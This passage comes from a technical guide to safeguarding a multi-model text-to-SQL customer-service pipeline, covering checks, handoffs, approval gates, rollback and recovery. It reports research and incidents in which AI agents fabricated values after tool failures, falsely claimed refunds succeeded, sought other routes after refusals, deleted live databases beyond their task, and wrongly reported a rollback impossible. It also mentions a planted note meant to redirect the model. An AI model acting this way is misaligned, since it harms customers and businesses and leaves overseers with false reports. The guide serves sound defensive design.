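The product counts only runs without any error, so it doesn't show what happens after an error. Suppose the query model counts order 101 twice and returns a total of $200. The action model may correct this by adding up the list of orders and passing on $160. The error may also have no effect, because the customer only wanted a refund and the reply never mentions the total. In the worst case, a later stage magnifies the error. If the shop gives a $20 voucher to anyone who spends $180 in a quarter, the wrong total costs the shop money. The share of correct replies can therefore be higher than 90.3%, but the product doesn't measure the harm from the remaining errors.

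Now add a check that catches 75% of the wrong queries, and let the assistant refuse those requests. Wrong answers from the query stage fall from 5% of requests to 1.25%. For 10,000 requests, and assuming the check never rejects a correct query, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage right | 9,031 | 9,031 |
| Refused | 0 | 375 |
| Wrong query goes through | 500 | 125 |
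| Right query, error in a later stage | 469 | 469 |

The check turns 375 possible wrong answers into refusals but adds no right ones. With the check in place, the later stages cause almost four times as many errors as the query stage, so the next check should go in those later stages.

### An experiment with 346 planted errors

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how errors pass through a chain of four models that writes financial reports. The first model, the only one given the company filings, extracts figures from them, and the second calculates changes and ratios from those figures. The third turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the fourth reviews the prose for consistency.

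After the first model finished, the researchers planted 346 errors in its figures across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Their example changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second model then calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the analysis as well structured.

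Errors became harder to detect as results moved through the pipeline. Without the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of errors in the first model's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference values caught 91.9% in the first output and 67.1% in the final report.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements, using the same kind of numeric program as the check:

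| | No checks | One check at the end | A check after every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check after the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as the 76.9% caught by all three checks together. The quality score fell partly because, in 87 of 266 cases, the next model left a gap where the check had removed a wrong figure. The score also rewarded consistency regardless of truth, so a smooth report based on a false figure could score well.

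Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because the final check could only detect errors, so flagged errors stayed in the report. The shop could withhold a flagged reply, and the 67.1% detection rate suggests that this would stop many late errors. The last of the three checks flagged only 10.7% of the planted errors, but that figure understates how well it worked, because only 24.6% were still in the text by then.

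The results are also limited because the study changed only numbers, leaving out missing filters and misread columns, and used models that were already old in 2026. The most important limit for the shop is that the study's checker had the correct figures to compare against, which a live pipeline doesn't have for a query. If the shop's checker compared the reply with the query result, it would approve $200, because the database did return $200. The query checks that Alrashed and colleagues tested, which work without a correct answer to consult, caught 64% of errors.

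### Why a second model often can't correct the first

When a check finds an error, the pipeline still has to handle it, and asking a model for a better answer is less reliable than it sounds. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied what happens when models revise answers to mathematics and science questions. In one method, three copies of a model read each other's answers and could change their own over five rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed its own answer. The study covered five models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1, in 14 combinations of model, test and method.

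When a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the combination. Most of these wrong answers replaced other wrong answers. By the researchers' count, fewer than 2% of all changes started from a correct one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, probably because a majority vote among the three copies corrected some answers. The small Llama model lost nine points on school mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with so few changes from correct answers, so the 2% figure may be unreliable.

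In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) examined where uncorrected errors begin. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with that proposal in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak rotated GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through these roles on 673 questions. Most of the failures that no later model repaired started with the planner, whose error rate ranged from 0.8% to 40.5% depending on the model and the test. The later models repaired errors at rates of 1.3% to 10.0% and made correct answers wrong at rates of 0.25% to 1.9%.

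The planner's large share is partly due to the design, in which its "plan" was already a complete answer that the later models could only keep or change. But the shop's query model is in a similar position because both the refund and the reply depend on its result.

Later models can also reduce unsupported claims. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models in a row write about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. In a claim-by-claim analysis, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a claim, and only 7.3% made an error worse. However, the models also deleted or wrongly "corrected" some sound claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

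### Where to put the checks

According to all four studies, a later model can't be relied on to remove an error, and an uncorrected error can become the basis for everything after it. The studies differ on how often later models help, probably because those models had different information to work with. In the photosynthesis test, every model received the original prompt and all earlier answers, and could use facts from its training. In the financial chain, the later models received only the previous model's text. The shop's pipeline is more like the financial chain, because no training data contains customer 5's orders.

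None of the four studies used a database, where there is a better option than asking a model to think again. The executor can run another query and get new evidence. Customer 5's request already produces two results that should agree, the total and the list of orders. Ordinary code can take each order number in the list once and add up the totals:

$40 + $60 + $60 = $160.

If the query model used the faulty join for the total, the code detects the mismatch between $200 and $160 and stops the request before the figure reaches any other model. The comparison misses mistakes that both queries share, such as the wrong dates, but it requires almost no extra computation.

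A check belongs immediately before the first step that would make an error damaging or hard to recognise. The shop needs checks at three points. The query and its result should be checked before any model uses the figure. A refund should be checked before the executor contacts the payment provider. The final check has to come after the reply is drafted, because the answer model can introduce new errors while drafting it.

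When a check fails, the executor can handle the error like a rejected refund call, giving a reason and allowing a limited number of corrections. It shouldn't ask the answer model to work around a doubtful figure, because, as *Never the Number* (2026) points out, users can't tell a plausible wrong number from a right one. The system in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) makes this decision outside the model. It samples the query model several times, grades the answer, and then shows it, shows it with a warning, or withholds it and gives the reason. If the shop withholds a figure, the software should leave it out of the answer model's prompt so the model can't mention it.

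### When a failed lookup produces an answer

The answer model can also invent a figure when it receives none. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with 1,024 questions. Each question asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance or the stock of a product. The model has to call the tool, which returns something unusable on every attempt.

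An honest reply reports that the lookup failed. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value, either invented or copied from garbled data, or if it withheld the value but gave a false reason, such as a policy against revealing balances. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer, according to its description.

With a typical developer's prompt, 14.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies were dishonest. Almost everything depended on whether the tool reported its failure:

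| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Response without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

Each row covers 86 questions, so the smaller percentages rest on only a few replies, but the difference between signalled and unsignalled failures is too large to be chance. The prompt also affected the rate, which was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

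Added instructions in the prompt cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. They required the model to begin its reply with a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED", and they listed the cases that count as failure. Only telling the model to verify the result left the rate at 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. Software can also read the line and block any reply that lacks it.

Every tool result in the test was unusable, so the shop can't tell from it how often the new line would make a model reject a good result. The main model is also old, and another Gemini model graded its replies, with a human check of only 30. The three other models tested, two of them smaller, showed the same pattern, but newer models may do better.

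The cleaner solution is to report the failure where it happens. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that tests each tool result against expected properties. If a property doesn't hold, the software keeps the raw result in the message and attaches a notice listing the tool, the property, and the expected and observed values. This turns an unsignalled failure into a signalled one, and models in Sethi and colleagues' test almost always reported signalled failures honestly. The software can do this only for properties its developer specified.

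### Three empty lists

The shop's most dangerous silent failure is an empty list. Suppose a customer asks what they spent from July to September, and code adds up the orders that the query returns. Three different events can give the answer model the same empty list and a total of zero.

| What happened | How it becomes an empty list | What the reply should convey |
|---|---|---|
| The customer placed no orders | The query correctly finds no rows | No orders from July to September |
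| The result exceeded the size limit | The cut falls inside the first row, and the software discards the incomplete row | The assistant couldn't load the full result |
| The database denied the query | The executor catches the error and returns an empty list to avoid crashing | The assistant couldn't look up the orders |

Only the first customer spent nothing. If the pipeline passes only the list to the answer model, even a perfect model would give all three the same reply.

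SQL adds a complication of its own. When no rows match, `SUM(total)` returns one row with the value `NULL`, not zero and not an empty result. A row count of 1 then looks like a successful lookup, although there is no figure in it. The query should therefore count the orders too:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) AS spent, COUNT(*) AS orders
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 5
  AND order_date >= '2026-07-01'
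  AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

If `orders` is 0 and the query ran without an error, the assistant can state that the customer placed no orders. If `orders` is 3 and `spent` is `NULL`, the totals are missing from the database, so the assistant cannot answer.

### What each handoff should contain

To keep these cases apart, the executor can wrap every query result in a fixed structure. For customer 5 it might look like this:

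```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "description": "Spending before refunds, July to September 2026",
  "rows": [{"spent": {"value": 160.00, "unit": "USD"},
            "orders": {"value": 3, "unit": "count"}}],
  "row_count": 1,
  "truncated": false,
  "query": "SELECT SUM(total) AS spent, COUNT(*) AS orders FROM ...",
  "run_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:03Z"
}
```

The executor fills in these fields, because a model that wrote its own status could mark a failed query as successful. `status` shows whether the query completed, was denied by the database, timed out or failed for another reason. The units keep the answer model from treating a count as an amount of money. `run_at` matters because the query may have run before the refund, or on a replica that was a few seconds behind.

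The `truncated` field has to describe what the answer model receives, which may be less than what the executor received. In the Chicago crime assistant described in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), the model that drafts the reply receives only the first ten rows of any result. With the same limit, an order-lookup assistant could tell a customer with 14 orders that they have placed ten, even though the query was correct and returned all 14.

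The query text is for the later checks and for staff who investigate a complaint. The software should leave it out of the answer model's prompt, since the reply could otherwise reveal table names. The answer model still needs a short description of what the figure covers. A developer can write this in advance for a fixed query. For free SQL, a model has to write it, and it may describe what the customer asked for instead of what the query calculated.

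The answer model must also receive any restriction on a figure, for example that the bestseller was calculated only from customer 5's own purchases. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how often such restrictions survive when one model hands work to another. They survived all 120 handoffs when software passed them on directly, about 65% when a model summarised them, and only 23% when the handoff left an unresolved approval to the next role. In the shop, the executor should therefore send the original result to both the action model and the answer model, so that neither depends on the other's summary.

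A structured format does not achieve this by itself. In Barrak's tests, a structured handoff raised one all-Claude pipeline's accuracy on programming questions from 61% to 98% but made almost no difference on logic questions. It also cost two to three times as much as a single model. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, pass a user's requirements to other models. Even without an attacker, the final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free text and 56.2% with JSON. That difference, three runs out of 48, could easily be chance.

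Structure is more useful when code checks the content. In another part of the same study, software compared decisions with a list of the user's requirements and caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke one, while a model doing the same job caught 59.0%. But the software could enforce only the listed requirements, which a model had extracted from the request, sometimes wrongly. Omissions are also harder to catch than contradictions. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) found that typed facts with visible sources mainly reduced errors and did little for coverage. The shop can partly make up for this by keeping a list of what the customer asked for. If the customer asked for a total and a refund, code can check that the reply addresses both.

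### Letting code write the numbers

Even with correct input, a model can write a wrong number. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), which proposes a protocol for verifying figures against their source data, cites a test in which a model received an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. The shop can avoid most such errors by not letting the answer model write figures at all. The model drafts a sentence with placeholders:

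```text
You spent {spent} on {orders} orders from July to September,
including the duplicate.
```

The executor then inserts $160.00 and 3 from the query result. It rejects any draft that contains an undefined placeholder or digits outside the placeholders. If the reply needs a difference or a percentage, code should calculate it first and supply it as another placeholder, so the model never does arithmetic.

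Some errors remain possible. The model can put an existing placeholder in the wrong sentence, for example by writing that the shop has refunded `{spent}`, which would tell customer 5 that the refund was $160 instead of $60. It can also make numerical claims without digits, using words such as "twice", "most" and "nothing". And if a wrong query returns $200 and no earlier check catches the error, the code still inserts $200.

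For the most common requests, the shop doesn't need the answer model. A developer can write the reply in advance and leave blanks for code to fill in. These replies sound more mechanical, but nobody has to check them for invented facts. The shop then needs the answer model only for questions the developer didn't foresee, and if one of the model's drafts fails a check, the shop can send a prewritten reply instead.

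### Claims about completed actions

Falsely telling a customer that the refund has gone through may do more harm than giving a wrong total, because the customer stops asking. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such statements in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. Agents that failed at an airline or retail task claimed success in 45% to 48% of cases. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist in the database. About 6% of all conversations, including successful ones, ended with a false claim of success.

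The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen reasoning model, which often reasoned, without checking, that the action must have worked. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. This figure comes from one set of tasks with 15 false claims, so something other than the independent check may explain the difference.

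False claims can also set off further actions. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported seeing a flight reservation that it had never verified and then created two real calendar events for it.

Advani tested five models, with several prompts, as judges that read the conversation and decide whether the task succeeded. None scored above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect judgment 100%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, a simple classifier based on word statistics found 72% of the false claims, while the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

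The shop can check the reply against the executor's record of every call instead of guessing from the wording. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for each call, with the tool's name, a timestamp, the number of results, and key facts from the output, such as prices and dates. It then compares the reply with the receipts. The check fails if the model claims five results when the receipt records three, or if the model makes a claim about a call that has no receipt. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simpler rule that marks an answer as fabricated if it asserts a tool's result when no tool returned any output.

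In the shop, the executor can choose the sentence about the refund according to the receipt:

| Payment provider's response | Sentence in the reply |
|---|---|
| Refund confirmed | We have refunded $60.00 for order 103. |
| No response yet | We are waiting for confirmation of your refund for order 103. |
| Refund rejected | We couldn't refund order 103 automatically. Our staff will look into it. |
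| No request sent | No sentence about a completed refund |

The signature protects a receipt that passes through a model or another company's service, but it adds little if the receipt never leaves the executor. The answer model might still claim elsewhere in the draft that an action succeeded, so the executor should also search for words such as "refunded", "paid" and "cancelled" outside the sentence it inserted. Because a word search misses unusual phrasings such as "your money is on its way", a classifier like Advani's could serve as a second check, provided the developer trains it on the shop's own conversations.

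### Private data in the reply

A reply can be accurate and still disclose something it shouldn't. Suppose another customer mistypes their order number as 103 in the contact form and includes a home address in the message. The message becomes a note on customer 5's order, so row-level security lets the query fetch it, and the answer model may include the address in a summary. Staff remarks pose a similar risk, because customer 5 may be entitled to see the order but not a remark that staff suspect them of abusing refunds.

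The best protection is to keep such text out of the answer model's prompt. For each type of request, the developer lists the fields the customer may see, and the executor removes everything else from the result. A question about spending needs the total and the number of orders, but not the notes.

The executor should still scan the reply after inserting the figures and sentences, since inserted values can contain private data too. It can look for email addresses, telephone numbers, card numbers and web addresses. The scan needs a list of legitimate exceptions, such as the customer's own email address from the login session and the shop's own website. The fraudulent web address from the planted note in the first section isn't on the list, so the scan would stop it. If a note instead persuaded the model to ask for card details in the chat itself, the scan would miss the request because it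 would contain no address.

Pattern searches also miss private facts stated in ordinary words. A search for numbers or addresses would not flag "Our team has doubts about your recent claims". A model can review replies that draw on free text, but with the same risk of misses and false alarms as the guard models described earlier. If either check flags a reply, the executor should send the fixed sentences with the verified figures and pass the rest of the question to staff. If it asked the answer model to try again, the new draft could disclose the same remark in different words.

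## Approving writes and recovering from bad ones

The executor can check a refund, but only customer 5 can confirm that they want it. Staff must decide on other changes. People also approve bad changes, so the shop needs ways to reverse them.

### Which actions need consent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage they could do. The software blocks forbidden actions, runs low-risk ones without asking, and sends the rest to a person. The shop might use these rules:

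| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | Possible damage | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen a complaint | Yes | A few minutes of staff time | Run |
| Refund a $60 duplicate | Not reliably | $60 | Ask the customer |
| Refund $2,000 | Not reliably | $2,000 | Ask the customer, then staff |
| Delete hundreds of support notes | Yes, for 30 days | Lost evidence and complaints | Ask staff |
| Drop a table | Only from a backup | The shop's records | Block |

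The customer's consent shows that they want the refund, but it doesn't protect the shop. A dishonest customer will approve a large refund, so staff have to approve large ones too.

### What the approver has to see

Customers never need generated SQL that changes data, but the shop might allow it for staff. Suppose a stranger has attached the note with the fraudulent web address to hundreds of orders, and a staff member asks the assistant to delete every note that contains the address. The model writes:

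```sql
DELETE FROM support_notes
WHERE body LIKE '%refund-desk.example%';
```

This is exactly what the staff member asked for. But nine customers have quoted the address in order to report the fraud, and the statement would delete their messages too. The SQL gives no hint of this, whereas a good preview does:

```text
Delete 321 support notes that contain "refund-desk.example".
Senders: 312 without a login, 9 logged-in customers (view notes).
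No other table changes. You can restore the notes for 30 days.
```

The executor should take these figures from the database, not from a model's description.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

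The approver needs more choices than yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that let people approve, edit or reject an action. Here the staff member could exclude logged-in customers, leaving 312 notes, and the executor would then produce a new preview. Some systems instead ask for approval of a whole plan. This interrupts people less often, but nobody knows which rows the plan will change until its queries have run.

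### How well people judge generated SQL

Showing generated SQL to someone who can read it does not reliably catch errors. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool that generated editable SQL with GPT-4o. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries.

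With so few participants, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one person whose tool kept timing out. The kind of error is more informative than the gap. Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible result. Asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

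Explanations may not help much either. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people with varying knowledge of SQL tried to repair queries that models had got wrong. They fixed about 56% of them, and 30% of the hard ones. They edited some queries without help and others with step-by-step explanations, diagrams or a chatbot. Success rates by method ranged from 53% to 60%, and the differences were not significant.

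An approver has an easier job because they can reject a bad query without repairing it, and most participants found the step-by-step explanations useful for spotting errors. But the participants worked only on faulty queries, while an approver sees mostly good ones and has less reason to look closely.

### When approval becomes routine

Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of file damage. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

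In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested approval in a controlled study. The 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. A second saw only the actions that a model selected for review, and a third wrote rules in advance for which types of action to allow, block or ask about.

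| Group | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model selects what to ask | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and excluding it lowers the first group's rate to 32%. But 12 of the 34 people in that group approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet. No real money or files were at stake, so people may be more careful with their own.

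The second group was no stricter than the first, even though it had far fewer prompts and the model had selected all seven unrequested actions for review. Sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so tiredness is unlikely to explain all the mistaken approvals. Many participants may have found the extra actions useful. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Its few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without relying on anyone's attention.

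The shop should therefore use fixed prohibitions where it can and ask staff to approve only decisions that depend on the case. It also shouldn't widen the assistant's permissions just because staff have approved the last fifty requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work. The study found that agents look for another route after a refusal. When staff reject a deletion, the executor should therefore close the request before the model can propose it in another form.

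### Trying a change before keeping it

A *transaction* groups database changes so that they all take effect or none do. The executor can use one to produce the preview:

1. Open a transaction and run the generated `DELETE`, with a clause that returns each deleted row.
2. Count the rows and save their ID numbers.
3. Cancel the transaction with `ROLLBACK`, which restores the notes.
4. Show the preview to the staff member.
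5. After approval, open a new transaction, delete only the notes with the saved numbers, and make the change permanent with `COMMIT` if the count still matches.

The executor shouldn't keep the original transaction open while it waits for approval, because other programs couldn't change those notes until someone answered. Saving the ID numbers limits the approval to particular rows, so if a tenth customer reports the fraud in the meantime, the approved deletion won't delete the new message.

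For simple changes, the executor can count the matching rows without deleting anything by putting the same condition in a `SELECT COUNT(*)` query. But either count can miss changes in linked tables. Suppose the shop's database automatically deletes a customer's orders and order lines along with the customer. Deleting customer 5 would then remove one customer, three orders and four order lines, but PostgreSQL would report only one deleted row. To find the other seven, the executor has to count the rows in the linked tables before and after the deletion, inside the transaction.

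`ROLLBACK` can't recall an email that a database function sent during the trial. It also can't undo `DROP TABLE` in MySQL, where the statement takes effect immediately, even inside a transaction. PostgreSQL can roll it back.

For larger changes, such as restructuring a table, the developer can use a *branch*, a copy of the database that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. The developer makes the change on the branch and tests the application against it. If everything works, the developer runs the same statements on the live database, because replacing it with the branch would lose any orders placed during the trial. A branch contains real customer data, so it needs the same access restrictions as the original, and it must not have working keys for payments or email.

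### Reversing a change

Soft deletion makes mistaken deletions easy to reverse. The executor fills in a `deleted_at` column for the 312 notes instead of removing them, and gives them all the same batch number. Restoring them takes one statement that clears the column for that batch. The query model should read the table through a view that leaves out deleted rows, or its answers will include them. A scheduled job can remove the notes permanently after 30 days, under an account that the pipeline can't use. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, the shop has to delete it permanently.

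Soft deletion doesn't protect values that an `UPDATE` overwrites. For those, the database can save the old version of each row in a history table. When reversing a bad update, the executor should restore a row only if it still has the bad value, because someone may have corrected it since.

*Point-in-time recovery* can repair damage that nobody planned for. The database server regularly saves a full copy of its data and keeps a log of every later change. Suppose a bad statement empties `orders` at 14:03:20 and staff notice at 14:40. An administrator loads the last full copy onto a new server and replays the log up to 14:03:19. It is better to copy the missing orders from there into the live database than to switch the shop to the new server, which would lose 37 minutes of new sales.

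Recovery depends on the full copy and the log surviving. The shop should keep both under a separate account whose password the pipeline never receives and set a period during which nobody can delete them. The read replica from an earlier section isn't a backup, because it copies a deletion from the main server within seconds.

When an action has effects outside the database, the shop can only take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one as far as possible.

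| Mistake | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for the wrong order | Ask the customer to pay again | The customer may refuse |
| Email with a wrong total | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on the first email |
| Another customer's address in a reply | Tell the person affected | The recipient still knows the address |

If the executor holds each email for five minutes, staff can cancel it during that time. Steps like sending email should also come last in a task, after the ones that can still fail.

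*GoEX* (2024) presents a system that runs a model's action first and lets the user check the result afterwards, with an undo function for bad results and *damage confinement* to limit the harm. An outcome is often easier to judge than the code that produces it. A staff member who sees that nine customer complaints have disappeared will understand the problem, even without knowing SQL. But undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and many of the wrong results in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study looked plausible. The shop can't rely on undo for refunds and disclosures, so it needs limits in advance, such as a maximum amount per order.

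### Three deleted databases

Three well-documented incidents show what happens without these protections. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had told it to freeze the code, but it still had permission to change the live data. Replit acknowledged in its announcement of a later fix, listed by PulseAugur, that applications had until then used one database for both development and live data.

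Lemkin then received a message from the agent that a rollback was impossible. He tried anyway and posted that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. Whoever is in charge of recovery should therefore check the backup system directly instead of relying on the model that caused the damage. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases, with the agent's sessions connected to the development one.

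On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS had created the access token the agent used only to manage web domains, according to the founder's account quoted by The Daily WTF, but the token gave access to the company's whole account at Railway, its hosting provider. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms this and adds that Railway's API deleted data immediately, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

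Crane wrote that the backups were stored in the deleted volume and disappeared with it, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Both agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing from Crane, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, so much of the delay probably came before the restoration started. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo deletions made through its programming interface, too.

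Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. An agent can type the name too, so the confirmation has to go through a channel that the agent can't access.

In late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal project and let it run commands on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reconstructs what happened from the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. The command can use a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so the developer lost the contents of all 22 tables.

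The developer had no separate test database, restricted account or confirmation step. A confirmation prompt showing only the command might not have helped, because "diff" sounds like a harmless comparison. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, some of it from backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*.

All three cases involved coding agents with far more access than their tasks required. They show how much damage excess privilege can do, but not how often a pipeline of three models fails.

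### Databases redesigned for agents

Several companies have since built reversal into the database. Neon, a database provider, describes checkpoints that save Replit applications' code and data together, so a user can return to an earlier state with one click. Both are restored because old code may not work with a newer table structure. Brewster and Chávez, in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, describe instant copies of files and versioned databases in which an agent can experiment. However, returning a live shop's whole database to a checkpoint would erase recent orders, so checkpoints are better suited to development.

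According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), version 8 of Prisma's tool no longer has a shadow database or a command that resets everything. When an update would destroy data, the tool lists each destructive operation, and the user's consent covers only that list. Every change to the database's structure also specifies the version it starts from, and the tool won't run it on a database in any other state, which would stop many changes from being run on the wrong database.

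Madden also describes a planned service that would try a change on a copy of the live database, then back up the live database before changing it. The agent would never need a password that lets it alter the live database. Madden is promoting a product but concedes its main limit, that no tool can stop an agent with the database password from connecting directly and running any command.

### The refund from preview to receipt

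For customer 5, the executor stores a proposed refund with the order number, amount, customer number and an expiry time. It then displays this preview with a button:

```text
Refund $60.00 for order 103 to the card you paid with.
Order 102 stays as it is.
We can't cancel the refund once you confirm.
```

The button is part of the shop's website and works only in customer 5's login session. The executor shouldn't accept a model's report that the customer agreed in the chat, because the model could misread a message or follow malicious instructions in a note.

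Customer 5 presses the button at 9:16:00. The executor repeats its checks on the order, changes `refund_state` from "none" to "pending", and commits this before contacting the payment provider. If the executor crashes at this point, the database still records the unfinished refund. The executor then sends the request with the key `duplicate-refund-103`, which prevents a second payment if it has to repeat the request.

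By 9:16:10 the provider has not answered. The request may never have arrived, the provider may still be working on it, or the provider may have paid and the confirmation got lost. A database transaction can't settle this, because `ROLLBACK` doesn't change the provider's records. The executor therefore changes the state to "unknown", and the reply is that the shop is waiting for confirmation.

| `refund_state` | What has happened | Next step |
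|---|---|---|
| none | No approved refund | Show the preview |
| pending | The customer has approved | Send the request |
| unknown | The request timed out | Ask the provider, or repeat the request with the same key |
| refunded | The provider has confirmed | Issue the receipt |
| rejected | The provider has refused | Pass the case to staff |

At 9:17 the executor queries the provider about the refund. A missing record wouldn't prove the refund failed, since the original request may still be on its way. The executor repeats the request with the same key. This time the provider returns the stored outcome, which shows that it paid the $60 at 9:16:03.

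If the provider stays unreachable, the executor has to stop repeating the request before the provider deletes the key. If the key lasts 24 hours, the executor might stop after 12 and alert staff to check the provider's records. Until they have an answer, nobody should change the state back to "none", because that would let the customer request the refund again.

Once the provider confirms the refund, the executor changes the state to "refunded" and stores a receipt with the provider's reference number, the order, the amount and the time. The receipt also includes the preview and the time customer 5 approved it, so staff can later check what the customer agreed to. The customer then gets a second message confirming that the shop has refunded $60.00 for order 103.

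## Testing the whole pipeline

Each of the shop's three models can pass its own tests while the pipeline fails customers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. The agent makes two calls that each succeed but together exceed the budget, and testing either call alone would miss the problem.

Improving one component may not improve the answers. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) reports what each component contributed to a chatbot that LinkedIn built to write SQL for its employees. Adding a step that repairs faulty queries raised the share that compiled from 76% to 95%, but the share rated correct or nearly correct stayed at 47%. In the Chicago crime assistant described in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, a filter for irrelevant questions rejected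 8 of the 96 test questions in every run, so even a perfect query model could not have scored above 91.7%.

### Six outcomes to count

The shop should therefore send complete requests through the complete pipeline and sort the results.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Right answer | Customer 5 spent $160 |
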